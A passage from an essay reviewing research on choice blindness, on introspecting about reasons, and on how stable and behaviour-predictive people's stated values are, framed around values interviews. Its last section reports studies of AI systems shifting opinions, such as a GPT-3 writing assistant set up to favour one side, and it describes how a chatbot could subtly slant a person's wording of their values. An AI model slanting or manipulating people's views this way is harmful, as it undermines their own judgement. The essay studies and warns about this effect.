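Later experiments had conflicting results on whether altering people's stated views also changes how they intend to vote. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered Swedish voters' answers on election issues, and their voting intentions shifted. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated this in the street and online before an Argentine presidential election, and voting intentions did not shift. The most direct criticism comes from Grassi and colleagues in *Restoring sight in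 choice blindness* (2025). They asked people to choose between pictures on a computer, sometimes showed them the one they had rejected, and measured their pupils while they looked at it.

| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Changes that people reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | moral principles | 34% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | current moral issues | 49% |
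| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Swedish election issues | at most 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in the street | Argentine political issues | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Argentine political issues | 45% |
| Grassi and colleagues | choice of photograph | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | choice of face | 60% |

Grassi and colleagues argue that many people notice the change and say nothing. In their experiment with photographs, people later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and their pupils widened at swaps whether or not they reported them. Ten of the 41 participants never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the false outcomes were part of the experiment. This is good evidence about photographs, but the evidence about faces is less convincing because people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils widened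 there too.

People noticing the trick but keeping quiet may also explain less of the park results. Hall and colleagues showed people the trick afterwards and asked whether they had suspected anything, and few said they had. But a person who has just defended government surveillance may not want to admit that she had noticed something wrong. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more mismatches when the experimenter seems less reliable, so deference to the experimenter evidently plays some part.

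Under either explanation, Ruth's agreement is poor evidence that an interviewer's summary is accurate. If the summary gets her wrong, she may not notice, or she may notice and let it go because the interviewer seems to know what it's doing. A fluent chatbot may get fewer corrections than a counsellor who loses her place in her notes.

If Ruth accepts a wrong card, the mistake could also spoil a later test of stability, because when she repeats it a month later she may be remembering the card rather than stating her own view. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) describes an experiment in which people answered questions, defended some answers that had been altered, and then tried to remember their original answers. When people had missed an alteration, their remembered answer moved towards it 68% of the time. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all.

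The Argentine results give some reason to think that sources of meaning are firmer than survey opinions. People can apparently defend an altered answer without giving up the commitment it was supposed to support. In the street version, the researchers altered enough answers to place people on the other side of the election, and nobody who had named a candidate switched. When asked why, some mentioned a strong emotional aversion to voting for the other party. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

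Dan's reason for baking is presumably more like the vote. If his counsellor's notes said that he loved baking because he could do it quickly, he would surely object. Subtler changes are a greater risk. Ruth might not object if "I let them see what is going on in me" became "I let them show me what is going on in them", though the new wording would lead her to act differently at lunch. Researchers could test for this by changing one line of a finished card and asking its owner to read the card aloud and explain it.

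They could also ask how sure the person is of each line. In the online Argentine experiment, people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't ask to correct them. This may be partly because the program moved every altered answer to just past the middle of the scale, where answers look half-hearted. Even so, it makes sense to ask a follow-up question when someone agrees to a line hesitantly.

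### Reasons that are easy to give

Interviewers often follow an answer by asking why. La Cour and Schnell's counsellor asks this about every chosen card, and laddering consists almost entirely of such questions. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives some grounds for caution about this practice.

In one experiment, 43 female students saw a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, two of which were photographs of cats with captions. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and chose one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons took an art poster, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a caller asked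 each student questions about her poster, including whether she still had it, whether she had hung it up and how much money she would want for it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson and colleagues think that the students gave whatever reasons were easiest to put into words. It is easy to say what is good about a humorous poster, such as one of a cat on a rope, and students gave about twice as many reasons for liking these posters as for disliking them. Their ratings then followed their reasons very closely. The researchers think that the reasons faded over the next few weeks and the students' usual taste returned, so those who had taken a humorous poster regretted it. This last step is partly conjecture, since only eight of the students who gave reasons took a humorous poster, and the study could not show that these eight accounted for the regret.

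The better-known version of this finding comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), in which 49 students rated five strawberry jams and the researchers compared their ratings with those of trained tasters. The correlation was 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams and 0.11 for those who first analysed their reasons. Newell and Shanks point out in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader) that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have been relying on blurred memories. Five students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the trained tasters, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

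Expert opinion is also an odd measure of whether somebody likes a jam. The poster study is more useful here because it relied on the students' own later satisfaction. Nobody is an expert on what Ruth finds worth caring about, but her own view a month later is at least relevant evidence.

### Whether slow reflection is safer

The effect of giving reasons extends to values, although a person who spends an hour, or eight weeks, on what matters in life is doing something different from a student judging a poster. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, found that people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed how they regarded those values, but only when the researchers had not supplied them with supporting reasons. They explain this by suggesting that values are like truisms, which nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. A person who has always thought equality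 important may never have needed an argument for it, and may be disconcerted to find that she can't produce a good one.

This change is not necessarily a mistake. In *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, Bortolotti contrasts the psychological findings with the philosopher Richard Moran's view that people can speak with authority about their attitudes when they have formed or defended them based on their best reasons. If Ruth considers why openness matters and comes to care about it less, Moran could say that the new attitude is more fully hers than the habit it replaced. Taylor would ask whether the change had cleared up a confusion. Neither could defend the change with much confidence if it came from whichever reason was easiest to put into words, or if Ruth went back to her old view as soon as she stopped thinking about it.

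Spending more time on reflection may not help by itself. Wilson and colleagues say that longer and deeper reflection might not have the same bad effects, but they also mention a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. What a person knows and what they reflect on may matter more. Giving reasons had less effect on students who had taken more art courses, and earlier studies found no disruption when people concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them.

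There is also evidence that reflection can help. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people who had a chance to reflect on themselves were better at recognising feedback that confirmed their self-view. Their self-ratings were also closer to their friends' ratings of them. The benefit depended on the kind and length of reflection.

The warning about reasons probably applies to slow reflection too, but more in some cases than in others. Dan has baked the same loaf every Sunday for six years and knows it as well as the art students knew their Monet, so asking him why it matters probably won't mislead him much. Asking Walt why he loves fishing would be riskier, because he has never had to explain it and might just say "peace and quiet", as people do about fishing. Edelman's interviewer asks what a person was attending to before asking what made it meaningful,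 which seems the better order. A last session some weeks later, with no fresh discussion of reasons, would show which answers had lasted.

### What stays the same

When people answer the same questionnaire twice, their values look quite stable. Scores on Schnell's individual scales correlated at 0.72 over six months. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three in four people who scored above average on a source of meaning the first time would do so again. That is respectable for a population, but a counsellor who relied on a six-month-old profile would still be wrong fairly often about which side of the average a client was on.

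Maio and Olson's account suggests how values can last for six months and yet shift when somebody asks for reasons. A truism can be very stable because the person who holds it has never examined it and gives the same answer from habit. If Ruth has said "honesty is everything" since she was nineteen, her consistency may partly reflect how seldom anyone has asked her what she means. Stable answers to a printed item are therefore weak evidence that someone has articulated their values.

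Some of the change in people's stated views reflects a real change in their values. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, a meta-analysis, builds on earlier evidence that people's values shift after such events. It also draws on Schwartz's theory that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values tend to rise with it and conflicting ones may fall.

This pattern could help distinguish real change from careless answering. If Irene filled in a values questionnaire before and after her diagnosis, and security and tradition had both risen while stimulation had fallen, the changes would fit the pattern. If security had risen, tradition had fallen and stimulation had risen sharply, an interviewer might first ask whether she had been tired that day. He should ask rather than assume, because real changes can also fit the pattern poorly, as when a woman takes up Spanish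 during chemotherapy.

### Why people do not always act on what they say

Some values also predict behaviour better than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared how important people said each of Schwartz's ten values was with how often they did things that express it. The link was strong for stimulation and tradition, but only slight for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence (caring for people close to them). The weaker link for benevolence probably doesn't mean that people were less sincere about caring for their families than about wanting excitement.

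Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure is responsible. Nearly everyone visits a mother in hospital, including people who would rather not, because relatives and neighbours expect it. Counting visits would therefore show little difference between Ruth, who values caring for Irene, and a cousin who visits for fear of being talked about, so it couldn't confirm Ruth's statement even though it was true. By contrast, nobody expects people to go bungee jumping, so those who do it mostly want to.

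Other circumstances can hide a value by preventing the behaviour that would express it. Irene's illness stopped her cooking, and people on low incomes seldom travel. Values also conflict. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of prosocial and antisocial behaviour, recommends looking at the whole structure of a person's values to understand what they do. A man who values both adventure and security may stay at home every summer, and his behaviour would then show only that he values security.

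Measurement error weakens the observed link further. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between valuing helpfulness and how helpful people are over a year is 0.6. A researcher measures the value with a questionnaire that has a reliability of 0.6, and measures helpfulness by recording who stayed behind to stack chairs on one afternoon, which has a reliability of 0.2. She would then observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.21. She might conclude that people hardly act on this value, even though most of the drop from 0.6 came from recording their behaviour only once.

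These explanations can also become excuses. If circumstances can explain every failure to act, no behaviour can count against a statement, and a man could spend his children's whole childhood at the office while still saying that they come first. To prevent this, the interviewer should ask Ruth, before looking at what she did, when she would expect to act on her card, what might stop her, and what she would do instead. If she then had time, privacy and a friend who asked how she was, and she hid from him all ten times without minding, there would be good reason to doubt the card.

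### How much an AI can shift an opinion

AI writing assistants can influence the opinions people express. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, was an early demonstration. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

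The models have since become far better at open persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven tested, and Grok was the least. If the difference extends beyond politics, two teams using the same interview questions could influence people to different degrees because they chose different models.

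Conversation may add less than people expect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring a message to the person, or letting people discuss it with the AI, persuaded them little more than a single generic message. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, with no sign that they could raise it. Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews, by contrast, left people surer of their sources of meaning than text boxes did. Their AI asked questions and did not argue, which may explain why their result differs from that of the political experiments.

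A values interview resembles the writing assistant in offering people sentences that they then adopt as their own, although it isn't meant to persuade anyone, unlike the chatbots in these political experiments. A chatbot that spends fifteen minutes helping Ruth word a single card could still slant the card without arguing for anything, and she could object only if she noticed.

Policy opinions and sources of meaning also differ in how easily a person can spot a chatbot's mistake and how likely someone else is to correct it. Ruth knows far more about her friendship with Dan than about tariffs, so she can check a suggestion about the friendship against years of lunches. But if a chatbot misleads her about tariffs, she will sooner or later hear the other side from a newspaper or a colleague. If it tells her that she hid from Dan, when it would be truer to say that she gave him no room to be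 afraid, she is unlikely to hear the truer version from anyone unless she shows Dan the card.
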